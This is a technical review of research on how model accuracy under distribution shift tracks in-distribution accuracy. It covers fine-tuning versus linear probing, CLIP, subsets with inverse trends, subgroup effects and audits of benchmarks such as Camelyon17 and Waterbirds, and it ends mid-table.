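In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar et al. (2022) proved that fine-tuning can raise in-distribution accuracy but reduce performance under shift, even when every feature keeps its relation to the label. They compared fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained layers and trains only the last one.

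The model is a two-layer linear network for regression. The first layer, B, turns an input x into a few features, and the "head", v, combines these into a prediction v·(Bx). Pretraining supplies a good B. The training inputs vary only in some directions, and the shifted inputs vary in others as well. Fine-tuning changes B only in the directions that the training inputs cover, because the gradient is zero in every other direction. The head, however, affects predictions in all directions.

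A worked example (not from their paper) shows the damage. The correct answer is y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. In training, x₁ and x₂ vary independently with variance 1, and x₃ is always zero. After the shift, x₃ also varies independently with variance 1. Pretraining supplies one feature, proportional to 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ + x₃ and scaled so that its squared coefficients sum to 1.

Linear probing can only rescale this feature, and its best head is 1.72. Fine-tuning starts from a head of zero and also changes the coefficients on x₁ and x₂. With very small steps, the squared head minus the sum of the squared coefficients stays constant, which determines where training ends. The coefficients on x₁ and x₂ grow, so a head of 1.06 is enough to fit the training data. The coefficient on x₃ does not grow, so the smaller head gives x₃ too little weight in the prediction.

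| Method | Final weights on x₁, x₂, x₃ | In-distribution squared error | Shifted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.09, 0.89, 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 1.00, 1.00, 0.61 | 0 | 0.153 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Kumar and colleagues' theorems generalise the first two rows. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of linear probing's error under shift to fine-tuning's approaches zero. This holds throughout fine-tuning, so early stopping does not remove the problem. If the features are imperfect and fine-tuning converges to a local minimum, fine-tuning has lower in-distribution error than linear probing with probability 1. Both results also exclude a few special alignments between the features and the training inputs.

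They tested the prediction on ten shifts with deep networks:

| Average accuracy | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | Linear probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Under shift | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

Linear probing did better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were the rebuilt versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which were the mildest shifts. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted data, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. As the theory predicts, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images further than those of shifted images, though the average distances were close (0.0188 and 0.0167).

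The advantage of linear probing depends on good pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues found that with weaker features, fine-tuning could also do better under shift. This may explain why Wenzel and colleagues, whose networks were pretrained only on ImageNet, found full fine-tuning better on most tasks when the whole training set was available.

None of the three explanations of the line directly covers this trade-off. The closest result is LeJeune and colleagues' theorem for labels that depend on directions in which the training inputs never varied. In that setting the models have no information about the new directions, whereas here pretraining has supplied the information and fine-tuning damages it. The trade-off also depends on comparing only these two methods. Across the average accuracies of all three methods in the table, the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy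 is about zero.

### CLIP and the data behind it

CLIP can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet, by picking the class whose written description best matches the picture. In this "zero-shot" use, it lies well above the line. Training it further on ImageNet brings it back towards the line on some shifts, and how much it loses depends on the training method. Kumar and colleagues report these accuracies for one CLIP network:

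| Test set | Fine-tuned | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (in distribution) | 81.7% | 79.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 70.6% |

On ImageNetV2, both classifiers lie within 1.5 points of the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ordinary models, so a researcher who tested only on that dataset would take both for ordinary models. On ImageNet-R, the classifier with the lower ImageNet accuracy is 18 points more accurate than the other.

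CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in the size of its training set, in learning from captions and in its "contrastive" loss, which rewards matching each picture to its own caption. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* rules out all three as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Changing the source of the training images, from captioned ImageNet pictures to the photo collection YFCC, altered robustness substantially. Andreassen and colleagues had suspected that CLIP's robustness came from its zero-shot evaluation. They matched JFT's categories to ImageNet's and tested a network trained on JFT but not on ImageNet. It had as much effective robustness as CLIP, with an ImageNet accuracy about five points lower. Both findings are consistent with the idea that broad training data create effective robustness and that later training on a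 narrower dataset removes it.

The error-similarity account and the Gaussian account both allow for this departure, but neither predicts how large the surplus will be.

Models built on CLIP can still follow a linear trend among themselves. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports a strong one across most image benchmarks for linear classifiers trained on one frozen CLIP network, with Camelyon17 again an exception. The label-free check, which compares how often models agree, gave the right slope only when the classifiers started from different random weights. When they differed only in the order of the training data, they agreed too often under shift, and the average relative error of the accuracy forecasts on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 15% to 37%.

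### Whether large pretrained models share one line

In the same paper, 11 language models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families were fine-tuned on a question-answering task. They had been pretrained on different collections of text, but all fell on one line under shift, unlike vision models with different pretraining. The suggested reason is that text collections resemble one another more than image collections do, but the paper did not test this.

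A larger study of the training data came a year later. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared over 6,000 checkpoints of language models, using loss, the penalty for giving the correct text a low probability, in place of accuracy. For models trained on the same data, losses on two datasets followed

L₂ ≈ K · (L₁ − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that the models could reach and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data moved the whole curve substantially. Even removing duplicate texts shifted it slightly. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which processes text by a different mechanism, hardly moved it, and neither did changes in model size or optimiser.

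These results need not conflict with the single line for question answering. The question-answering models had all been fine-tuned on the same task, which can put different models on the same line, as it does on ImageNetV2. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested their models without fine-tuning. Loss and accuracy can also behave differently. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Mamba never did better than chance, so a plot of its accuracy would have shown a flat trend, yet its loss followed the curve closely.

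Recent work on vision models also finds that architecture matters little once in-distribution accuracy is held constant. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on gradually increasing changes to images, found higher shifted accuracy in larger models. But when it removed the effect of in-distribution accuracy, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy within the DeiT3 family of vision transformers was −0.36, so the extra parameters gave no advantage beyond higher in-distribution accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) altered the structure of attention, the mechanism by which these networks combine parts of an image. The largest change covered half of the difference between networks trained by two methods, but effective robustness did not change accordingly. If pretraining data determines the line and architecture mostly does not, a population of many architectures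 trained on one dataset is less varied than it looks, and its close fit to a line is little evidence about models trained on other data.

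## Averages over a test set that hide opposite trends

A model's accuracy under distribution shift is an average over thousands of test examples. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy may do better on most of these examples but worse on the rest. The average can still rise with in-distribution accuracy, and a plot of the averages will then show only the rising trend.

### A mixture of two trends

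The simplest mixture, which is an original calculation and not a published result, has two kinds of shifted example. Let a be a model's in-distribution accuracy. On most shifted examples the model is right with probability a, as before the shift. On the remaining share p it is right with probability 1 − a. Then

shifted accuracy = (1 − p)a + p(1 − a) = p + (1 − 2p)a.

This rises with a when p is below 1/2, stays at 50% when p is exactly 1/2, and falls when p is above 1/2. With p = 0.2:

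| In-distribution accuracy | On the opposed 20% | On the other 80% | Whole shifted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 56% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 62% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 74% |

Across these models, in-distribution accuracy has a correlation of 1 with accuracy on the whole test set and −1 with accuracy on the fifth with the opposite trend. The model with 90% in-distribution accuracy is the best choice on average but the worst for anyone whose data resemble that fifth.

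Wrong labels alone can produce this mixture. In a two-class task, a model that predicts the true label with probability a matches a wrong label with probability 1 − a. If a share p of the labels in the shifted test set is wrong at random, measured accuracy follows the same formula.

Overall accuracy on the shifted test set can rise with in-distribution accuracy even when accuracy falls on more than half of the examples, if it falls slowly enough. Let p be the share of these opposed examples. Suppose that for each point of in-distribution accuracy gained, accuracy falls by m points on the opposed examples and rises by n points on the rest. Overall accuracy then rises whenever (1 − p)n > pm. With n = 1 and m = 0.2, it rises for any p below 0.83.

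This resembles Simpson's paradox, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes as a relationship that reverses when the population is divided. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) also includes cases like this one, where some subgroups follow the overall trend and others oppose it. The trend cannot reverse in every part of a test set if all models are evaluated on the same examples, because the slope for the whole set, on linear axes, is the average of the slopes for its parts, weighted by their size. If the overall slope is positive, at least one part must also have a positive slope. This limit does not apply when different groups of models are pooled, which is how the inverse trends within single pretrained networks could disappear from the combined Camelyon17 plot.

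### Searching for the inverse part

Salaudeen and colleagues, who set the thresholds of 0.3 and −0.3 for rising and inverse trends, looked for opposed examples in standard benchmarks without deciding beforehand what those examples might have in common. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table with one row per model and one column per shifted example, containing 1 where the model is right and 0 where it is wrong. For a chosen subset size S, it looks for the S columns that make

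correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples)

as low as possible, with both accuracies on the probit scale.

There are too many subsets to try them all, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. A penalty of λ(S − sum of the weights)² keeps the total near S. This method finds a good subset but not necessarily the best one.

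Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per benchmark, with image architectures from AlexNet to vision transformers and language models from BERT to GPT-2. The benchmarks included CivilComments, two hospitals from Camelyon17, and PACS with sketches as the shifted data. In Terra Incognita, models identify animals photographed by an unfamiliar wildlife camera, and in VLCS they recognise objects in photographs from a new collection. In the chest X-ray task, models train on four collections and then judge whether images from a fifth, from another institution, show any abnormal finding.

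The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Benchmark | Correlation, whole shifted set | Largest inverse subset | Correlation on it | Rank correlation on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
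| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say the subsets sometimes contain more than half of the standard shifted set, but this is true only for the chest X-rays. Smaller subsets of the X-rays gave stronger negative correlations, such as −0.99 for 30,000 images. They also say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. This is true for most of the benchmarks, but on hospital 5 and PACS the rank correlation is positive, so a minority of unusual models probably accounts for the negative correlations they report there.

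The size of a subset also overstates how many examples oppose the trend. Adding examples that every model gets right brings the models' accuracies closer together but doesn't change their correlation on linear axes. For example, a shifted test set might have 10,000 examples, of which every model gets 7,000 right. Better models do better on another 2,500 and worse on the remaining 500. The 7,000 and the 500 together form an inverse subset with 75% of the examples, although better models do worse on only 5%. Because OODSelect must select a fixed number of examples, its larger subsets are likely to include such neutral ones.

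### Could the search succeed by chance?

A search over so many subsets could find an inverse trend in pure noise. Suppose 1,000 models answer 20,000 examples by tossing coins, so that their answers are unrelated to their in-distribution accuracy. On about half of the examples, correctness will correlate negatively with in-distribution accuracy by chance, at −0.025 on average. If someone selects those 10,000 examples, the random variation mostly cancels while the small correlations add up, and accuracy on the subset correlates with in-distribution accuracy at about −0.93. For a new set of coin-tossing models tested on the same subset, the expected correlation is zero.

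Testing on new models is therefore essential. Salaudeen and colleagues ran the search on 60% of the models, used another 20% to choose its settings, and reported correlations for the remaining 20%. Because the split was random, related networks such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 could still appear on both sides. In a further test, they kept whole architecture families apart, for example by searching with ResNets and testing on vision transformers. At least for the chest X-rays, the strongest case, this weakened the inverse trends but did not remove them, a result that chance cannot easily explain.

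Three other ways of choosing examples show what the search adds:

- Random subsets kept the rising trend. For 5,000 chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 with random selection and −0.98 with OODSelect.
- The most frequently misclassified examples mostly gave weak correlations, though not always. The correlation reached −0.44 on chest X-rays and −0.51 on hospital 5. For many of the smaller subsets it was exactly zero, probably because no model got any of the examples right.
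- The images least like the training images, as measured by CLIP's features, often gave positive correlations.

Difficulty and unfamiliarity therefore do not explain the selected subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute them to spurious correlations. Their comparison with frequently misclassified examples does not rule out label noise, although they argue that it does. A mislabelled example is hard if every model's prediction differs from the label, but opposed if only the better models' predictions do, and OODSelect will favour the opposed ones. Label errors need not be common either, if neutral examples fill the rest of the subset. Hospitals may also differ in what they count as a finding, and models that learned one hospital's standard well would then do worse on images labelled by another's.

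If the subsets reflect spurious features, their examples should have something in common. The best evidence comes from the chest X-rays, which have medical and demographic records. The subset and the full set had nearly the same share of images without a finding (39% and 38%), so the search did not just pick out one class. However, the share with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, rose from 61% in the full set to 68% in the subset, and sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed significantly. With so many images, even small differences are statistically significant, and none of these differences identifies the feature that caused the models' errors.

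Salaudeen and colleagues searched for each subset size separately and also found that the smaller subsets shared more examples with the larger ones than random selection would produce. This overlap shows that the search is stable, but it doesn't show that the selected examples have a meaningful feature in common. For photographs, they used a language model to propose descriptions of what set the selected images apart. On Terra Incognita, these included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible for a wildlife camera. But on VLCS, whose classes are birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, one description was "x-ray or radiographic". Salaudeen and colleagues call this method inconsistent.

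All these controls test new models on the same examples. A stronger test would be to train a second classifier to recognise opposed examples, apply it to new images from the same hospital or camera, and check whether the inverse trend reappears among the images it selects. If it did, that would show that the subset represents a recognisable kind of case rather than a list of individual images.

The inverse trends also depend on the model population, as the one on CIFAR-10-NEG did. Vision-language models not trained specifically on these tasks showed positive correlations on the selected examples, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the original and shifted data may both differ from what these models were trained on, or may both have been in their training data.

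### Majority and minority subgroups

When researchers know the subgroups in advance, they can plot the two trends directly. Liang and colleagues did this for pairs of subgroups, one more common in training than the other. For each dataset, they trained 500 models by combining five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths.

In the resulting "moon shape", accuracy on the minority first falls as accuracy on the majority rises, then turns upward. The ratio of majority to minority is 90:10 in training and 50:50 after the shift, so shifted accuracy falls only where the minority loses more than one point for each point the majority gains. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92% on the majority and falls from 60% to 59% on the minority, in-distribution accuracy rises from 87.0% to 88.7% and shifted accuracy from 75.0% to 75.5%, so a plot of these two averages doesn't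 show the minority's decline.

The bend in the relationship depends on a spurious correlation. Liang and colleagues found that the relationship stayed curved on the probit scale for three datasets with a spurious correlation, including a cats-and-dogs set in which 88% of the cats were indoors and 88% of the dogs outdoors. It became linear on that scale for three other datasets in which one subgroup was merely rare, such as cartoons among photographs. When they strengthened the spurious correlation in a set of CIFAR-10 images, while keeping the number of training images, the class sizes and the subgroup sizes fixed, the relationship became more curved.

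Other choices mattered less. The curve appeared at each training length, with and without pretraining, and with methods designed for distribution shift, such as IRM. It also appeared with three PACS subgroups of equal size, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the curve does not require unequal subgroups. But that PACS curve may reflect only the choice of axes, since the curve for their two-subgroup version of PACS became linear on the probit scale.

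Their theoretical explanation starts from the accuracy gap between subgroups. For a two-class task, it is

gap = [P(Y=1)·P(Y=0) / (P(Z=1)·P(Z=0))] · |π₁ − π₀| · |TPR − TNR|.

Here Y is the class, Z = 1 marks the majority, and π₁ and π₀ are the shares of classes 1 and 0 that belong to the majority. TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on classes 1 and 0. Suppose the classes are equally common, π₁ = 0.9 and π₀ = 0.3, so the majority makes up 60% of the data. A model that is right on 95% of class 1 and 75% of class 0 then scores 90% on the majority and 77.5% on the minority. This 12.5-point gap would be zero if π₁ equalled π₀.

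Liang and colleagues suggest that models differ mainly in how readily they predict class 1. Raising the true positive rate lowers the true negative rate along the ROC curve, and the curvature would also bend the plot of subgroup accuracies. They call this setting simplified, and it has two problems. The theorem assumes that, within a class, the input is unrelated to the subgroup, which rules out a visible background that differs between subgroups. An ordinary ROC curve also bends the wrong way, because it makes minority accuracy fall more steeply as majority accuracy rises, whereas the observed curve turns upward. If both classes have normally distributed scores two standard deviations apart, moving the threshold in the example above takes majority accuracy from 75% to 84% and then 87%, while minority accuracy falls from 90% to 84% and then 72%.

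A model that learns the spurious feature before the core feature produces this shape. In this original example, the core feature has mean 2 in the direction of the label, and the spurious feature has mean 1 in that direction for the majority and −1 for the minority. Both features have variance 1, as does a nuisance feature with weight 1.

| Core weight | Spurious weight | Majority | Minority | In distribution (90:10) | Shifted (50:50) |
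|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 1 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 70.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 90.9% | 50.0% | 86.8% | 70.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 95.8% | 71.8% | 93.4% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 97.9% | 89.0% | 97.0% | 93.5% |

Between the first two models, in-distribution accuracy rises by 21 points and shifted accuracy stays level, but minority accuracy falls by 26 points. After the second model, all of these accuracies rise. Liang and colleagues ran a simulation that fits this account, with core features ten times as noisy as the spurious ones. Their logistic regressions reproduced the moon shape until training converged, when the models clustered near 100% accuracy on both subgroups. But on real images, the curve persisted among models trained for the same number of epochs, so something other than training time must explain why those models differ in their use of the core feature.

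The spurious correlation also makes the label-free check based on agreement between models less reliable. Models that rely on the same background make the same mistakes on the minority, so they agree more often than their accuracy would suggest. In all three datasets with a spurious correlation, the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so forecasts based on agreement would have overestimated accuracy.

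### One shifted set or several

A single shifted dataset covers only part of what a deployed model may encounter. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether good results on one shifted set carry over to another. They fine-tuned language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using up to 128 examples from one dataset, and tested them on seven others. The table gives average accuracy over three runs for the largest model in each family, fine-tuned on SNLI, where guessing would score 50%.

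| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OLMo2 leads by six points on average across the seven shifted sets. But it trails by 16 points on SciTail, which comes from science exams, and leads by 20 on PAWS, which contains deceptively similar sentences. Researchers who tested on only one of these two sets would reach opposite conclusions depending on which they chose.

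Final accuracies partly reflect how accurate each model is in distribution. To remove that effect, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and fitted a curve that predicts its accuracy on each shifted set from its in-distribution accuracy. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted accuracy. It resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from other checkpoints of the same model. The partial correlation, which is the correlation between the residuals on two shifted sets, shows whether the model tends to exceed the predictions for both sets at the same checkpoints.

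The partial correlations showed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither larger models nor a different training set made the correlations reliably stronger. Wenzel and colleagues had found that accuracy on other shifted test sets predicts accuracy on a given shifted set better than in-distribution accuracy does, but they compared different networks and did not first remove the effect of in-distribution accuracy.

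Some of the inconsistency may be noise. OPT was close to guessing on three of the seven sets, and where a model has learned almost nothing, its residuals are mostly random. The study also covers only one task, small training sets and models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out that the models had already seen some of the test data. Even so, beating the trend on one shifted set is weak evidence that a model will beat it on the next. Testing on several sets helps only if researchers report each result separately, since averaging the results can hide opposite trends, just as averaging over subgroups can.

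## The recorded exceptions, tested against the theories

In their July 2021 survey, Miller and colleagues reported three exceptions to the linear trend: tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, and one version of a dataset of wildlife photographs. Recht and colleagues had already proposed the difficulty account of the trend in 2019, and Mania and Sra had proposed the error-similarity account in December 2020. The third account, the Gaussian one, appeared in the survey itself. The dates matter because an account with adjustable quantities can often be made to fit an exception that is already known.

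### Tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital

In Camelyon17, the shifted images come from a hospital that stains and scans its slides differently from the training hospitals. Miller and colleagues trained neural networks and random-feature models from scratch with many random seeds. Among models with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy under shift ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Baek and colleagues later measured an R² of 0.26 for the neural networks.

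This is inconsistent with the difficulty account, under which two models with the same in-distribution accuracy have the same skill and so must score the same after any shift, apart from sampling error. The standard test set has 85,054 images, which would keep that error below half a percentage point if the images were independent.

A short calculation (not in the published work) shows which premise of the error-similarity account failed. If two models have 95% accuracy before the shift, each is wrong on 5% of the original images, so the other can be the only one that is right on at most 5%. With the ImageNet closeness values, that share could grow to at most 1.38 × 5% + 2 × 0.8% = 8.5% after the shift, so neither model could lead by more than 8.5 points. The largest actual gap was about 45 points, so closeness must have failed, however similar the models' errors were. For a gap that large,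 δ₂ would have to be about 7.7 instead of 0.38.

Under the Gaussian account, the exception could arise because new stains move the class centres along directions that the networks weight differently, or because they increase the noise more in some directions than in others. Comparing the class means and covariances of the networks' features at both hospitals, as Kim and colleagues did for noisy CIFAR-10 images, could distinguish between these explanations. None of the accounts had predicted that a change of hospital was likely to be an exception.

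Miller and colleagues tested several possible causes of the scatter. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed it. Strong data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, reduced it considerably. They also suspected that patches from one hospital are too alike to count as separate test examples. To test this, they made several near-copies of a small number of CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under shift varied much more across models when such copies formed the test set than when they formed the training set. If the 85,054 patches carried only as much information as ten independent images, an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of 16 points. That could explain the size of the scatter, but not why some networks are accurate on the new stain and others aren't.

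In October 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues found much stronger correlations, 0.99 and 0.80, for two Camelyon17 hospitals. Their held-out sets evidently differ from the standard test set, since they are at least 50% larger. Their 944 models also varied more in architecture and pretraining, and a wider range of accuracies tends to raise a correlation. Teney and colleagues had already found inverse trends among Camelyon17 models derived from the same pretrained network, so the pattern does not depend on the dataset alone.

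### Noise on small images

CIFAR-10-C applies 19 kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images. For brightness changes, the fit between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the corrupted ones had an R² of 0.940 across 519 models. The fit was even closer for fog, but for Gaussian noise the R² was only 0.44.

Miller and colleagues explained this exception after observing it, then tested their explanation by creating noise with matched covariance. As they predicted, this noise largely restored the linear trend. This is the clearest case in this literature of a theory being used to predict the trend for a shift that nobody had yet tried. The theory's reach is limited, however. Miller and colleagues say that an ideal theory would explain what separates rebuilt test sets and fog from simple added noise, and they suggest classifying shifts by the process that generates them.

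The difficulty account fails on Gaussian noise because the networks don't agree on which noisy images are harder. Corruptions are also convenient for testing the other two accounts. Corrupted images keep their original labels, so researchers can measure closeness or the change in class means without labeling the images again.

### New cameras and later satellite photographs

The task in the iWildCam dataset is to identify the animal, if any, in a photograph from an automatic camera. The shifted photographs come from cameras in new places, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line relating in-distribution performance to shifted performance (R² = 0.881, 66 models), and models trained from scratch followed a different line less closely (R² = 0.536, 63 models). The strength of weight decay during fine-tuning also changed the relationship.

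On satellite photographs, pretrained networks fell on the same line as the other models. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet helps a network tolerate changes of viewpoint, which is useful for wildlife cameras but not for photographs all taken from directly overhead. This fits the Gaussian account, in which pretraining data can contain information about the direction of the shift. The account allows for a second line but did not predict which of the two datasets would have one. Comparing networks pretrained on images with varied viewpoints to networks pretrained on images with a fixed viewpoint would test the conjecture directly. The trend on satellite images became inverse only in 2024, when Sanyal and colleagues added wrong labels and a link between region and class.

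The wildlife exception that Miller and colleagues list separately involves a different split of the in-distribution photographs into training and test sets. A possible cause is that automatic cameras take bursts of nearly identical frames. If frames from one burst end up in both sets, in-distribution accuracy partly measures how well a model remembers near-duplicates, which does not help it classify photographs from a new camera. All three accounts assume fresh, independent test examples, so they would not cover this kind of breakdown.

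### Classifiers that never trained on the task

ImageNet's classes include those of CIFAR-10, so a network trained on ImageNet can classify CIFAR-10 images without further training. Miller and colleagues found that when accuracy on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set is plotted against accuracy on the original, such networks fall on a different line from networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their line is closer to the diagonal, so they lose less accuracy than CIFAR-10 networks with the same original score.

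This result is evidence against the difficulty account even on a rebuilt test set, where that account otherwise works best. If the new images were only harder, classifiers with the same original accuracy would all lose the same amount. Miller and colleagues infer that part of the usual drop comes from training on CIFAR-10. The remaining gap below the diagonal suggests that the new images are also harder for current methods, although people do about equally well on both sets.

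Random guessing also moves a network off the line. On CIFAR-10.1, the line that Baek and colleagues fitted has a slope of 0.842 and an offset of −0.216 on the probit scale, so a network with 95% in-distribution accuracy should score 87.9% under shift. If half of its answers are replaced with random choices among the ten classes, its accuracy falls to 52.5% in distribution and 48.9% under shift. An ordinary network with 52.5% in-distribution accuracy would score 43.5% under shift, so the guessing creates 5.4 points of effective robustness.

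The error-similarity account predicts this exception. The mixture's errors are largely random, so on roughly 25% of images it is wrong where an ordinary network of equal accuracy is right. Among the 30 ordinary CIFAR-10 models, this rate, called the dominance probability, stayed below 8%. Measuring it requires labels only for the original test set, so the exception can be identified in advance.

### The audit of standard benchmarks

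Research on "domain generalization" looks for training methods that work on distributions absent from the training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets using a shared test suite, DomainBed. Ordinary training, done carefully, matched or beat the specialised methods.

Salaudeen and colleagues posted an audit of such benchmarks in March 2025 and revised it in August. The team judged most of the benchmarks misspecified because of their strong positive trends. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the datasets came from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts.

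The table below lists correlations for datasets in these collections. For the satellite photographs and the standard Camelyon17 test set, the correlation is the square root of the published R². The last column converts each correlation into an estimate of how often the more accurate of two randomly chosen models in distribution is also more accurate under shift. The conversion assumes that the two accuracies are jointly normal on the probit scale.

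| Dataset and shift | Models | Correlation | Pairs in the same order | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs, later years | 162 | 0.99 | 96% | Miller and colleagues |
| CivilComments, demographic groups | 710 | 0.98 | 94% | Salaudeen and colleagues |
| VLCS, another photo collection | 4,200 | 0.95 | 90% | Salaudeen and colleagues |
| Terra Incognita, a new camera | 2,980 | 0.89 | 85% | Salaudeen and colleagues |
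| Chest X-rays, another institution | 1,800 | 0.86 | 83% | Salaudeen and colleagues |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 0.81 | 80% | Salaudeen and colleagues |
| Camelyon17, standard hospital | at least 150 | 0.51 | 67% | Baek and colleagues |

All seven count as accuracy on the line by Salaudeen and colleagues' threshold of 0.3, but in-distribution accuracy predicts shifted accuracy better in some than in others. On PACS, choosing between two models by in-distribution accuracy would pick the worse one about one time in five. The spread around the fitted line is 59% of the total spread in shifted accuracy on PACS, compared with 13% for the satellite photographs. The 1% tolerance that Miller and colleagues conjectured for the satellite shift is therefore implausible for PACS, although both datasets count as accuracy on the line.

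According to Stanford HAI, the audit found that spurious correlations are a concern in CivilComments. Yet a few months later, the correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.98 across the whole shifted set. Both can be true because the trend is inverse on a subset containing nearly half of the comments.

### Benchmarks that reverse a feature on purpose

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced ColoredMNIST in 2019 as a task where using colour would backfire. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (2021) describes the construction. Digits from 0 to 4 get one label and the rest get the other, a random 25% of the labels flip, and the colour then matches the resulting label except at a chosen error rate. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time, regardless of colour.

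In the usual version, colour matches the label in 90% of one training group and 80% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. Suppose a classifier reads both shape and colour perfectly and follows colour in a share s of the images where they point to different labels. With training groups of equal size, a direct calculation gives

in-distribution accuracy = 75% + 10s and shifted accuracy = 75% − 65s, in percentage points.

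For all such classifiers, accuracy under shift falls linearly as in-distribution accuracy rises, by 6.5 points for each point gained. The classifier with the highest in-distribution accuracy, 85%, scores 10% under shift. This agrees with *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), in which standard methods kept high accuracy on the two training groups but did poorly when the colours reversed.

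The inverse line depends on the flipped labels. Colour mismatches the label in 15% of the training images here, so following colour raises in-distribution accuracy only if more than 15% of labels are flipped. With 10% flipped, a shape-only classifier would be right 90% of the time in distribution and a colour-only classifier 85%. Relying on colour would then reduce accuracy both in distribution and under shift, and the trend would be positive. Sanyal and colleagues found the same change of sign on their own version of the dataset, though they used other colour rates and tested on correct labels.

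Waterbirds, whose images combine cut-out birds with separate backgrounds, involves a similar comparison. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) explains that 95% of waterbirds in the training data appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, while the test backgrounds are evenly split. Suppose a classifier recognises the bird correctly with probability c, whatever the background, and follows the background in a share s of cases where the two cues conflict. Its in-distribution accuracy is c + s(0.95 − c), and its accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background is c(1 − s).

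| Bird recognition c | Share s following the background | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on mismatched birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 92.0% | 54.0% |
| 97% | 0 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 97% | 0.4 | 96.2% | 58.2% |

Reliance on the background produces an inverse trend among classifiers that recognise 90% of the birds, but a rising trend among those that recognise 97%, because the background is then the less reliable cue. Better pretraining could therefore reverse the trend on mismatched Waterbirds images without any change to the data. The calculation does not account for how confident the classifier is about each bird. A classifier that recognises 97% of the birds could still gain from the background if it used it only when the bird was unclear.

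### Which came first

| Date | Theory or finding | Relation to the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
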